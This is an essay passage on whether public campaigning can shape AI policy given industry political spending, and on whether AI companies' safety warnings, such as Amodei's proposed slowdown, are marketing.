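Some critics think appeals to the public are hopeless because politicians listen to money. By June 2026, political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In Britain, industry representatives had more than 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI in about a year. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that,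 after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy.

Other researchers have disputed that result, and it is an average over many questions that most voters never noticed. The votes on data centres show that organised residents can beat a rich industry when the decision is theirs. The industry's spending is also evidence against the critics, because it would have little reason to put $43.3 million into elections if voters had no influence over AI policy. That money does make campaigns against the industry less likely to succeed, which is a good reason to join an existing one instead of just writing one letter.

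Another complaint is that the companies' warnings are marketing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one possible reading of Amodei's September essay, but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader.

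The delay in November is some evidence against the marketing theory, because Anthropic had already sold its shares, and a company that only wanted to sound powerful could have issued a warning and kept training. This evidence is not conclusive, since a reputation for caution may help Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. Amodei's support for a binding law is harder to dismiss as marketing, but political groups backed by rival companies and investors say such a law would favour Anthropic.

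Karpf's objection would still matter if every executive were sincere, because a company that wants to slow down can change its mind when a competitor catches up, as Anthropic did with its pledge in February. A campaigner can ask her senator for a law that would hold Amodei to what he says without first deciding whether he is honest.
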